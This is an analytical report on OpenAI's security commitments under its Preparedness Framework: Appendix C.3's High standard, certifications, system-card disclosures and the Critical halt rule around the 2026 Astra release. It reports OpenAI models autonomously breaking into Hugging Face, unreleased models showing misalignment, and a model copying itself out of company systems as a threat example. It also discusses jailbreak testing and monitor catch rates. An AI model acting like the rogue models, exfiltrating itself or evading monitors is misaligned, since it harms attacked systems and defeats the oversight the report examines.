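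NIST SP 800-53, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), is a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that sorts controls into twenty families, from access control to supply chain risk management. One family is personnel security and another is awareness and training, so an organisation that followed the catalogue closely would cover the staff screening and training that Appendix C.3 leaves out. Organisations choose which controls to apply, and NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* provides starting selections for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, based on how much damage a failure would do. Appendix C.3 does not specify a baseline, so a company could reasonably claim to "align with" the catalogue at any of the three.

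FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, is the US government's scheme for approving cloud services that its agencies use. It has traditionally drawn its requirements from the NIST catalogue. FedRAMP certifies individual cloud services, and its public marketplace shows each one's class, from A to D. The class reflects the documentation and ongoing reports that the provider must supply. Class C corresponds to Moderate.

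OpenAI now has most of the credentials available to it under these schemes. It has ISO 27001 certification and a SOC 2 Type 2 report, and OpenAI (2026) announced in April that it had FedRAMP Moderate authorisation for ChatGPT Enterprise and its API Platform, through which developers use its models. The 2025 framework, published a year before that announcement, used the words "align with", which did not commit OpenAI to obtaining any credentials.

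OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists eight business products, including ChatGPT Enterprise, the API Platform and the coding assistant Codex, and shows which audits apply to each. A second list contains two government products, which OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* describes as separate versions that initially lacked some features of the commercial ones. Neither list includes the clusters where OpenAI trains models or the storage where it keeps unreleased weights, though a reader of Appendix C.3 might assume the certificates cover them.

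The audits probably cover some model weights. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* describes an independent evaluation of "the infrastructure supporting" its API and business products, and that infrastructure has to run the models. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also describes OpenAI's wider security programme as following ISO 27001 and protecting model weights. But a thief would target the least protected copy. For a model in development, that copy is likely to be on research systems, and the published lists don't show that an auditor has examined those systems.

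Even an audit that covered every copy of the weights would not show that they were safe from a capable state. An intelligence service can exploit a zero-day, for which no patch exists, recruit an employee with legitimate access, or tamper with equipment before delivery. It could steal the weights in any of these ways while all of OpenAI's controls worked as described. The audit schemes also developed largely to protect customers' and agencies' information, where a typical failure is a leak of records and a moderate rating is often sensible. OpenAI requires High security for models whose misuse could kill thousands of people, so NIST's top impact level seems a better match than the Moderate authorisation OpenAI holds.

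The certificates are still useful. Many break-ins exploit neglected basics such as old accounts and unpatched servers, and outside auditors are good at finding those. A laboratory that could not pass SOC 2 would have little chance against a state. NIST publishes tables that map its catalogue onto ISO 27001, but it warns readers not to "assume equivalency" between the two frameworks based on those tables.

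OpenAI recognised in 2025 that AI might need its own security standards. It pointed to work by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and to NIST's guidance on secure software development for AI. It called such standards "nascent" and wrote only that they "may" provide frameworks, so they add no requirements to the High standard.

### "Illustrative" or required

It is unclear whether OpenAI has to follow all sixteen practices. Appendix C is titled "Illustrative safeguards, controls, and efficacy assessments", and in its opening paragraph OpenAI warns readers not to take the safeguards as "a definitive or comprehensive list" of what it will apply to a launch. But Appendix C.3 introduces the practices with "We will require the following practices for High capability models".

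The title supports the looser reading, because it covers "controls" as well as safeguards. If the practices are only examples, OpenAI could replace round-the-clock staffing with something else and still claim to meet the High standard.

The stricter reading has more support. The warning in the opening paragraph mentions safeguards but not security controls, and the 2025 framework usually, though not always, distinguishes the two. In the appendices on misuse and misalignment, OpenAI offers tables of "possible examples" that it "could consider", but it uses no such language in C.3. The framework's table of thresholds also requires security controls "meeting High standard" and cites C.3, which would mean little if C.3 contained only suggestions. The most natural way to reconcile the passages is to read the sixteen practices as a minimum that OpenAI may add to.

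Whether the list is binding makes little practical difference for most items, because a binding duty to "embrace Zero Trust principles" is not much harder to satisfy than an optional one. It does matter for the few concrete items. For example, if OpenAI let employees log in with a password alone, it would break its own policy if the list is binding, but only depart from an example if the list is illustrative. OpenAI could settle the question by moving C.3 out of an appendix called "Illustrative".

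### One standard for every High model

OpenAI's April 2025 announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, describes High and Critical as "two clear thresholds that map to specific operational commitments". For security, only High maps to a list of practices, because OpenAI has not published a Critical standard. The High standard is not divided into levels.

High covers a wide range of ability. In cybersecurity, a model just short of Critical would be far more useful to a thief than one that has barely crossed the High threshold, but the same sixteen practices apply to both. OpenAI can protect the stronger model better, though the framework does not require it to.

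The Preparedness Framework defines no security standard below High. OpenAI applies least privilege to "all models", and measures such as managed laptops and on-call staff protect the whole company rather than individual models. Presumably OpenAI had most of these measures in place before it had any High model. The framework does not specify which ones OpenAI adds when a model reaches High.

A graded standard would name an attacker at each step, list the controls needed to stop that attacker, and tie the step to a range of model capability. The RAND security levels are built roughly this way, though they grade the attacker and not the model. The main advantage is that a company's security claims can be proved wrong, for example if it claims to stop organised criminals and a hired team of similar skill gets in within a week. Grades also help engineers plan. If they know that a model will probably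 need the next step in a year, they can start building it early, which matters because hardening is slow.

General commitments have some advantages over a detailed public list, which shows attackers what to expect and goes out of date as their methods change. A company may also spend its money on the listed controls while its real weakness is elsewhere. Nobody can easily prove that a network would withstand a leading intelligence service, so a company that committed to the top grades might promise more than anyone could verify. With general commitments, OpenAI can still use its threat models to fit the protection to each model.

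These arguments justify leaving configurations and product names out of a public policy, but they are much weaker reasons for leaving out which attackers the standard is meant to stop. Saying that the High standard should stop criminal groups but might not stop a major state would show the public what "High" means without helping an attacker.

OpenAI is also more precise about measurement in the neighbouring appendices. For misuse safeguards, it suggests measuring how often expert testers succeed with given resources and how long it takes to fix a known jailbreak. For misaligned models, it describes "canary evaluations", in which a model tries to get past deliberately weakened versions of OpenAI's security controls. If the model fails, the real controls are probably sound. Every safeguard table has a column for tests of this kind, but C.3 does not. OpenAI says in the body of the framework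 that it sets an efficacy threshold for each safeguard and uses a "similar" method for security controls, so it may have unpublished internal thresholds.

By August 2026 OpenAI was applying different levels of security to different work. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it wrote that it required "the strictest level of security safeguards" for work involving Astra or its cyber models, which implies that less strict levels existed for other work. It tied one monitoring requirement to models "of Sol capability or higher" and set a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something suspicious. Appendix C.3 still has only one level of security and sets no time limits.

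## How OpenAI decides and shows that the High standard is met

Under the 2025 framework, security is one part of a wider decision about each release, in which OpenAI judges for itself whether its protections "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It publishes a summary of its reasons, but nobody at the company has to certify that it follows the sixteen practices in Appendix C.3.

### From test results to a release

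OpenAI staff first run automated tests on the model and send the SAG a Capabilities Report with the results and any observations that affect how to read them. The SAG can decide that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a slower investigation. If the model has reached High, the SAG recommends putting the matching protections in place and assessing them, unless OpenAI has already done so.

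OpenAI describes the protections in a Safeguards Report, which should contain:

- the ways in which the release could lead to severe harm, each matched to "the associated security controls and safeguards"
- details about how well the safeguards work
- an assessment of the risk that remains
- any notable limitations of this information

Only the first item mentions security by name. An entry on theft might trace an intruder's path from a supplier's software to the storage that holds the weights, and list the controls along the way. On a strict reading, OpenAI need not report how well those controls work, because the next item mentions only safeguards. The omission is probably loose drafting, since OpenAI describes its methods for security controls and safeguards as similar.

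The SAG weighs the model's capability, the threat model, the protections, and the risk that other companies' models already create. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or conclude that the protections are too weak and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. It tries to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, makes the final decision. That person can reject the SAG's advice, accept the remaining risk, or decide without the SAG, which has no power to "filibuster". The board can reverse the decision or order a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. The committee can also delay a release until OpenAI has resolved safety concerns, according to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, prepared for the Paris AI summit of February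 2025.

Suppose a security review two weeks before a launch finds that former contractors can still read the model's weights. The SAG could advise delaying the launch until OpenAI has closed their accounts. The CEO could launch anyway, and the board would then have to learn of the problem and step in. The launch would arguably violate Appendix C.3's requirement that OpenAI strictly limit access to its models, but violating the appendix does not automatically stop a launch.

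### Who judges security

The SAG depends on the executives it advises, because OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. Members serve for one year, and leadership decides whether to reappoint them, so it could drop a persistent critic without dismissing that person. But inside advisers know the company's systems, and OpenAI can show them weaknesses it would not show an outside panel.

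Security is a difficult subject for the SAG, which the framework describes as cross-functional but does not require to include a security specialist. The group may ask for independent expert opinions, though OpenAI's example is expertise in biological risk. Under Appendix C.3, assessments of security controls go to OpenAI's leadership, and the appendix does not mention the SAG. OpenAI also promises there to share audit findings with "internal stakeholders", who may well include the SAG. Still, the framework would allow the group to judge a model's protections without reading the audits.

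This is better than the 2023 arrangement, in which the Security team both built the controls and assessed them. Employees also provide a check, because they can ask for a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation, and can report suspected violations of the framework, which OpenAI has promised to investigate. This may be the most useful check for security, since the engineers responsible for a control are the most likely to know if it was documented but never implemented.

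The timing of the Safeguards Report is harder to defend. OpenAI must have security controls in place for a High model during development, but it compiles the report for a deployment. By the time the SAG reads it, the weights may have been on OpenAI's servers for months.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for catastrophic risks, raised this problem after a three-week evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025. It thought the model was unlikely to pose the risks it had looked for, such as greatly speeding up AI research or spreading on its own. But METR noted that if it had found a serious risk, the best time to act would already have passed, because these risks also arise from internal use and from theft of the weights. OpenAI published this comment in its GPT-5 system card, the safety report released with the model. METR proposed assessing models before or during training and leaving a margin for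 further progress.

### What OpenAI has to publish

For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its evaluation of each Tracked Category, its reasoning for the decision and any other decisive information. If the model is above the High threshold, OpenAI will also publish information about its safeguards. It can redact or summarise all of this to protect safety or its intellectual property.

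The promise does not mention security controls. OpenAI can keep the Safeguards Report private, along with its security threat models, the results of simulated break-ins and the full text of any audit. The main exception is the periodic public summary that Appendix C.3 requires.

### When another company is less careful

The marginal-risk clause covers the case in which another developer releases a High or Critical model without protections comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI's reasoning is that such a release would raise the level of danger in the world and limit how much its own safeguards could reduce it. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, on three conditions:

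- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back this up.

The clause refers only to "safeguards", a word the framework uses inconsistently. If the word has its usual, narrower meaning here, OpenAI can relax refusals and monitoring but not protection against theft.

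The broader reading has more support. The passage on Critical models that uses "safeguards" for both comes directly after the clause, and the table of thresholds lists the High security standard in a column headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines". The clause also applies to all three Tracked Categories, including AI self-improvement. Security controls are the only protection the framework requires for a model that is High in that category, so OpenAI would have nothing to adjust for such a model if the clause did not cover security. The text therefore probably does let OpenAI lower its security controls.

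The conditions would make relaxing security hard to justify in most cases. If a rival offers a model with strong biological skills through a website and does little to stop misuse, a thief who stole OpenAI's model would still gain a copy that nobody can monitor or switch off, which the rival's customers lack. Weaker security at OpenAI would therefore add to the overall risk. The case for relaxing it is much stronger if the rival has published weights that anyone can download.

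It would also be hard for OpenAI to show that its security was still better than the rival's, because companies keep the details of their network defences secret, whereas anyone can test how readily two chatbots help with a dangerous request. An adjustment applies to one area of capability at a time, but a single set of weights contains all of a model's abilities. The GPT-5.6 models are High in both biology and cybersecurity. If a rival's careless release affected only biology, OpenAI would still have to protect the same files to the High standard because of the models' cybersecurity rating.

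OpenAI can also consider its competitors less formally. When the SAG decides whether protections are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", and it can do this without meeting the three conditions or announcing anything. A rival's weak protections could therefore make the SAG more willing to accept a given level of risk, even if OpenAI does not invoke the marginal-risk clause. OpenAI does not invoke the clause in its explanations of the safeguards for ChatGPT agent, GPT-5, GPT-5.3-Codex or GPT-5.6.

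The framework's table calls for misalignment safeguards when OpenAI uses a model with High cybersecurity capability internally on a large scale. OpenAI narrowed this requirement in February 2026, in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. It wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous, that it had intended the requirement only for models that can also act on their own over long periods, and that it would make this clearer in a future version.

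This explanation has some basis in the framework, which mentions long-range autonomy in its description of the risk but not in the requirement itself. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes. It was monitoring internal use of the model only after the fact, which it did not consider adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal risks. The High security standard does not depend on long-range autonomy, so it still applied. Security and internal risks do overlap, however, since one of OpenAI's examples of an internal risk was a model copying itself out of the company's systems.

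### How OpenAI has described its protection of weights

OpenAI had published some information about its security before it adopted the High standard. In its update for the Paris summit, it reported "significant investments" in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insider threats, to protect research infrastructure that included unreleased weights. It listed strict access controls, internal and external penetration testing, and a bug bounty programme, and said it was exploring new controls. The update also cited an earlier post that outlined the security architecture of OpenAI's research supercomputers.

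The update is useful because it covers research systems, which OpenAI's published lists of certified products leave out. But OpenAI wrote the update two months before the High standard existed and five months before treating any model as High, so the update cannot show that the company later met the standard.

*Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, which OpenAI published in June 2025, briefly describes how the company protects model weights. OpenAI relied on access control, infrastructure hardening, egress controls, monitoring and "purpose-built detections" for attempts to copy high-risk weights. Appendix C.3 does not name egress controls, which limit what can leave a network.

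OpenAI has since reused this description, with a few wording changes, in the system cards for ChatGPT agent, GPT-5, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.6.

### What the system cards disclose

ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and use software for its user, was the first release OpenAI treated as High. OpenAI did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice create a biological weapon. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the safeguards at length and presents this account as a public summary of OpenAI's internal Safeguards Report, which informed the SAG's finding that the safeguards were sufficient.

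The card covers security in two short paragraphs, which repeat the June description and add three internal programmes: Detection and Response, Threat Intelligence, and Insider Risk. The table compares this passage with the later cards. All the outside tests the card lists were attempts to get past protections against misuse, mostly with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals and monitoring. A universal jailbreak works for many different forbidden requests.

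| System card | Security controls named | Outside tests of safeguards | Goes through Appendix C.3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Access control, hardening, egress controls, monitoring, special detections, three internal programmes | The research group FAR.AI found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours. The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks, which OpenAI patched. | No |
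| GPT-5, August 2025 | The same | FAR.AI tested for 80 hours. The UK institute found one jailbreak that evaded every layer. | No |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | The same | The UK institute developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. | No |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | The same | Four private groups tested for over a month. The UK institute found universal jailbreaks in every round. | No |

None of these testers reported trying to steal the weights. They worked through the product or through special access that OpenAI gave them, and they measured what the model would do for a hostile user. Their results are good evidence about misuse but almost no evidence about whether an intruder could reach the weights.

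The wording of the security passage barely changed in a year. OpenAI's February 2026 card for GPT-5.3-Codex still described how the company protected the weights "used to power ChatGPT agent". In July 2026 OpenAI made one sentence more cautious. It had said that its internal programmes helped to "ensure" that it identified and blocked new threats quickly, and it now said that they were "intended to help" it do so.

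A network description that was accurate in 2025 might still be accurate in 2026, because most of these controls protect the whole company and OpenAI expects in its framework to reuse protections from one release to the next. But OpenAI does not identify any control that it added between the first card and the last, although its models became much better at hacking in that time. It ends the security passage in each card by stating that its security investments grow as models become more capable.

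In the cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, OpenAI said more specifically that it had additional security controls to reduce the risk of someone stealing a "helpful-only" version of the model. OpenAI uses this version for its capability tests. It almost never refuses requests, so a thief would not have to retrain it to remove refusals. OpenAI did not describe the additional controls, and it did not repeat the claim in the safeguards sections of the two 2026 cards.

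### Comparing the cards with Appendix C.3

The security passage can be set against the six groups of practices in the appendix.

| Group in Appendix C.3 | What the cards mention | What they do not mention |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | A Threat Intelligence programme | Which thieves OpenAI expects, or how often it reviews its threat models |
| Defence in depth | Layered defence, hardening, egress controls | Zero trust, encryption, isolated workloads |
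| Access management | Access control | Multi-factor authentication, managed devices, regular access reviews |
| Secure development and supply chain | Nothing | Code review, approval of changes, vetting of suppliers |
| Operational security | Monitoring, special detections, a Detection and Response programme | Round-the-clock staffing, patching, simulated attacks on OpenAI's systems |
| Auditing and transparency | Nothing | Outside audits, their findings, management oversight |

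OpenAI may well follow all the practices in the right-hand column. It described penetration testing and a bug bounty in its update for the Paris summit, and its certifications require outside audits. The Insider Risk programme goes somewhat beyond the appendix. But a reader of the four cards could confirm only that OpenAI claims to do something in four of the six groups, not that it meets any of the few testable requirements, such as multi-person approval for changes to critical infrastructure.

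Soon after the first card appeared, AI Lab Watch's post *ChatGPT Agent* called the card's security passage "one vacuous paragraph" and noted that OpenAI had not made clear whether it believed it had implemented the High standard. OpenAI wrote that it had activated the "associated safeguards", which might or might not include security. A forum version of the post added that a claim to have met the standard would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

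OpenAI listed its extra security controls among the safeguards for biological risk, and the SAG found those safeguards sufficient. OpenAI was therefore claiming that its security was good enough as part of the whole package, not that it followed each practice in Appendix C.3. A company could sincerely make the broader claim while falling short on some of those practices. OpenAI's description of its controls has some substance, since it names egress controls and an insider-risk programme, but it doesn't indicate how strong either one is.

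The cards for ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and GPT-5.3-Codex list the risks OpenAI thought its safeguards had not eliminated, such as undiscovered jailbreaks and untrustworthy people gaining special access. None of these lists includes stolen weights, and the GPT-5.6 card has no comparable list. The internal Safeguards Reports may cover theft, since they have to match routes to harm with security controls, but the public summaries present hostile users as the main problem. AI Lab Watch considers theft and misalignment more dangerous than misuse through OpenAI's own service.

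OpenAI says it leaves things out because some details could help attackers, yet it does publish the weaknesses of its misuse safeguards. For example, OpenAI reported in the GPT-5.6 card that its monitoring system caught 80.6 percent of the high-risk cybersecurity examples in a difficult test, so an attacker could learn that roughly one in five got through.

The same card lists mid-tier nation states, cyberterrorist groups and criminal operations among those who might misuse the model, and describes scenarios such as an intrusion into international banking systems worth billions of dollars. OpenAI is less specific about who is likely to steal its weights.

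### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In August 2026 it became unclear who at OpenAI was assessing the capabilities that trigger the High standard. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had shut down its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face. Senior staff in existing teams had reportedly taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risk, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* carried the same report and noted a wave of executive departures as the company prepared to go public.

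On 18 August, an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," but the Financial Times did not withdraw its report. The Next Web had published Constantin's article without first asking OpenAI for comment. The spokesperson said that OpenAI had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

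Constantin and OpenAI both describe the work as divided by subject under senior staff, and Constantin treats that arrangement as undisputed. They disagree about whether a team still exists in anything more than name. Constantin argued that no single team now had the whole picture, while OpenAI's answer implies that Jain does.

The decision process does not formally depend on the outcome, because the 2025 framework gives the Preparedness team no role in it. The SAG and the leader of the safety organisation, who seems to be Jain, oversee the framework. In early 2025, OpenAI described the Preparedness team's job as identifying, forecasting and measuring dangerous capabilities, and the team was not responsible for guarding the weights.

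Security could still suffer if the split made that work slower or less consistent, because OpenAI has to recognise that a model is approaching High before it can protect the model accordingly. A model's value to a thief also depends on its combined abilities. If one specialist assesses its biology skills and another assesses its hacking skills, someone still has to work out who would want to steal a model that is good at both.

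## The Critical level: halting development until a standard exists

The 2025 framework lists sixteen security practices for a High model. It lists none for a Critical model and instead requires OpenAI to stop development until it has worked out what protection would be good enough. In August 2026, the company had to decide how that requirement applied to Astra.

### What OpenAI committed to stop

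Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI could continue developing a model only if its post-mitigation risk, its score with protections in place, was High or lower. A model that scored Critical without protections could still meet this requirement. Work that made a model safer was exempt. For example, if a model had still scored Critical for hacking with protections in place, researchers could have kept training it to refuse criminals' requests, but not to hack better.

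In 2025 OpenAI replaced the score with a standard as the condition for continuing development. For Critical capability in any Tracked Category, the framework's table of thresholds requires the company to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard.

"Specified" is a weak word because a standard can be specified without being implemented. On this wording alone, OpenAI could halt development, approve a document and resume work the next day. A separate passage makes that harder to justify, because it requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a Critical model's risks during development. A document can't do that by itself, so OpenAI has to both write a standard and protect the model well enough while work continues.

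The 2025 text does not exempt safety work from the halt. Taken literally, it would stop researchers from training a Critical model to behave better. It might also stop them from testing the model, since OpenAI does not define "development". The framework does not specify who decides that a standard is finished, whether OpenAI will publish it, or whether the halt covers a model's successors.

In AI self-improvement, the halt could come too late. A model is Critical in this category if it lets OpenAI make a generation of progress, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, because research would already have been moving that fast for months before the company could confirm it. A model also qualifies if it is a superhuman research-scientist agent, and this criterion could give an earlier warning.

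OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. An expectation is weaker than a promise, but the plan made sense because the framework had no Critical standard and an update was the obvious place to add one.

### The July dispute over other models

The halt rule first became a public issue because two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*, asked safety advocates whether these models had already reached the Critical level.

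Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, thought it looked "awfully like" the unreleased model met the criteria. He asked whether OpenAI disputed this, and whether it would have safeguards that met a Critical standard before going any further. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, also thought a plain reading made the models Critical. The models had spent a weekend trying different attacks and chaining zero-days without human help. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

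Johnson also saw how OpenAI might disagree. The threshold refers to zero-day exploits "of all severity levels", and the flaws exploited in the Hugging Face attack may not have included the most severe kind, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's kernel, the core of its operating system.

OpenAI did not answer the question about the rating. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers. About two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that it had assessed Sol as High but gave no rating for the unreleased model. If Calvin was right about that model, OpenAI should have halted its development in July, before anyone at the company raised an alarm about Astra.

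### Astra from warning to release

OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after publicly warning about it. Several of the pauses in this period affected reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What it kept on hold |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra | Astra work that did not meet its stricter security requirements |
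| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in RL training, and said it would "evolve" the framework | Its largest planned RL run, and many Astra workloads |
| 28 August | Restarted the large RL run | Some smaller experimental runs |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release | Some smaller experimental runs |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra | Wide access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities |

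OpenAI reached its first conclusion on the night of 6 August, after a few days of tests, and announced it the next day. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*). Axios thought this could be the first time a leading AI laboratory had committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber concerns.

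The pauses had different causes, so not all of them are evidence that OpenAI was following the halt rule. The two-week RL pause covered training of the latest models that OpenAI intended to release, including some of Astra's. OpenAI has not given exact dates for this pause, but wrote on 1 September that it came after the Hugging Face incident. In the week of the Astra warning, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told the Black Hat security conference that the company was already "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". At least part of the slowdown therefore began before OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical.

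OpenAI held back the largest run, which was for future versions of Astra, for longer. This was mainly because it first wanted more evidence from smaller-scale training that its models were aligned, meaning that they behaved as intended and responded to human oversight. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the time that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

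That leaves the pause of 7 August as the only one that OpenAI tied directly to Astra's possible Critical rating, and it applied only to Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements. By 18 August, some training and evaluation of Astra met them. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that other research and work on customer products also continued. OpenAI described the paused work only as "a significant number" of workloads, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had stopped most of Astra's development or a small part.

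Under the framework, a Critical rating should start a halt unless OpenAI has already specified the necessary protections. OpenAI was already ending a halt when it rated Astra Critical, four days after restarting the large run.

### The evidence for the Critical rating

Astra scored 100 percent on the ExploitBench benchmark, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, into working attacks. It did so even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested. This is Astra's most impressive score, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the model may have learned about some of the flaws in training, as OpenAI suspected. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one task in which Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different one and used it to break in.

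OpenAI therefore built a newer test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after the period covered by Astra's training. Astra did much better on it than Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

The expert-led tests are more persuasive because they used real targets and gave the model very little help. OpenAI staff supplied a goal, source code and ordinary research tools, and let Astra run up to 64 subagents. They supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra had a working attack on a browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack at their request. Astra also attacked the kernel of a hardened operating system, going from an ordinary user's account to full control within 12 hours. This was the kind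 of severe exploit that Johnson thought might be missing from the Hugging Face case.

Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, and some of its attacks used zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

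The threshold requires exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI could have argued from Irregular's results alone that Astra was still High and that the halt rule did not apply. It deserves some credit for choosing the stricter rating. But by then the rating had fairly little effect on its plans, because OpenAI had already restarted its large training run and was two days from releasing the model.

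OpenAI initially reserved Astra's most advanced cybersecurity features for a small group of testers, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. This restriction was a safeguard against misuse and did not change the rating.

### Whether a Critical standard exists

OpenAI has not published a Critical standard. Its post of 1 September comes closest, in a passage on the safeguards that critical capabilities require. It set two goals for Astra, which apply both during development and before release:

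- The safeguards must prevent malicious actors from using Astra to exploit unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, or to attack hardened targets from start to finish.
- They must quickly detect and contain any harmful action that the model takes without authorisation, as a second layer of defence behind very good alignment.

These goals are more ambitious than anything in the High standard, but OpenAI set no minimums for them. It did not specify how quickly it must detect a harmful action or how much effort an attacker should need to get past the safeguards.

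The passage does not mention theft. The first goal could in principle cover it, because a foreign intelligence service that copied Astra's weights would be a malicious actor using the model. But the protections OpenAI described under that goal are mostly refusals, classifiers and account limits, which a thief could remove or ignore. OpenAI did strengthen its protection of the weights. Its system card has a separate two-paragraph section on security controls, which does not name the attackers the controls should stop.

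OpenAI may well have an internal standard. It wrote on 18 August that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements, and it described paused work as waiting to meet a new security bar. It also withheld parts of its internal Safeguards Report on Astra because they might help attackers. But in its posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September, OpenAI never used the term "Critical standard" or stated that it had specified one. The omission is strange because specifying the standard was the condition for continuing development, and OpenAI could have confirmed in a sentence that it had done so without revealing details.

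OpenAI's later publications have not supplied a Critical standard. In late September it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices for training. On 23 October it published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which describes how it contains models during training and evaluation. A Critical standard would have to cover more than that. OpenAI also chose not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. That decision suggests that OpenAI has a bar and is willing to enforce it, at least for releases, but outsiders have not seen the bar and so cannot check a model against it.

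OpenAI has started earlier in biology. None of the four tests it now uses for Critical biological capability put Astra at that level, so the halt rule does not yet apply in biology. But the company has begun developing four detailed threat scenarios for Critical models, and it held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders that helped it expand its list of possible safeguards. If it turns that list into a standard before a model needs one, it will have followed the order the 2025 framework envisaged.

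### The case that OpenAI kept to the rule

OpenAI began pausing work on Astra 25 days before it rated the model Critical, when it knew only that it could not rule out that rating. It used the time to strengthen its controls, at what it called "great cost and delays" to its research. After the SAG made its recommendation, OpenAI's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. Forlini said the pause was the first time OpenAI had stopped aspects of AI development in response to safety concerns.

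The rule's wording also helps OpenAI, because it requires the company to specify a standard but not to publish it. If OpenAI had specified by 7 August what protection Astra needed, work with that protection could continue and only work without it had to stop. This is roughly how OpenAI described its policy at the time.

Another argument for a partial pause is that a complete halt would have delayed the research that could make further development safe. OpenAI had to run Astra to find out whether it had reached the Critical level and to test the monitors that would watch it. It also moved safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first.

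Some outsiders welcomed OpenAI's pause. Helen Toner, a former member of its board, called it a positive sign and a possible guide for handling future safety concerns. She argued that laboratories should be judged on whether they give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars, not on whether they delay for a fixed period. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. Both were assessing the pause as a safety measure, not whether it satisfied the text of the framework.

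### The case that it did not

The framework required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified a Critical standard, but OpenAI let some development continue. OpenAI can defend this only if it had already specified the standard when it warned about Astra, which its own account makes doubtful. On 18 August, it wrote that it had defined the stronger requirements over the weeks after the Hugging Face incident. If it was still defining them on 7 August, the framework, read strictly, would have required it to stop all development of Astra until it finished.

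OpenAI would still have needed a finished standard even if the halt rule did not apply until it formally rated Astra Critical on 1 September. By then it was training future versions of Astra, and it released the model two days later.

The framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise a Critical model's risks during development, but OpenAI announced on 1 September only that Astra's safeguards did this "for release". The leadership's decision in the system card also concerns the public launch. OpenAI described many protections for Astra's development, and they may have been good enough, but it did not report a separate finding that they were.

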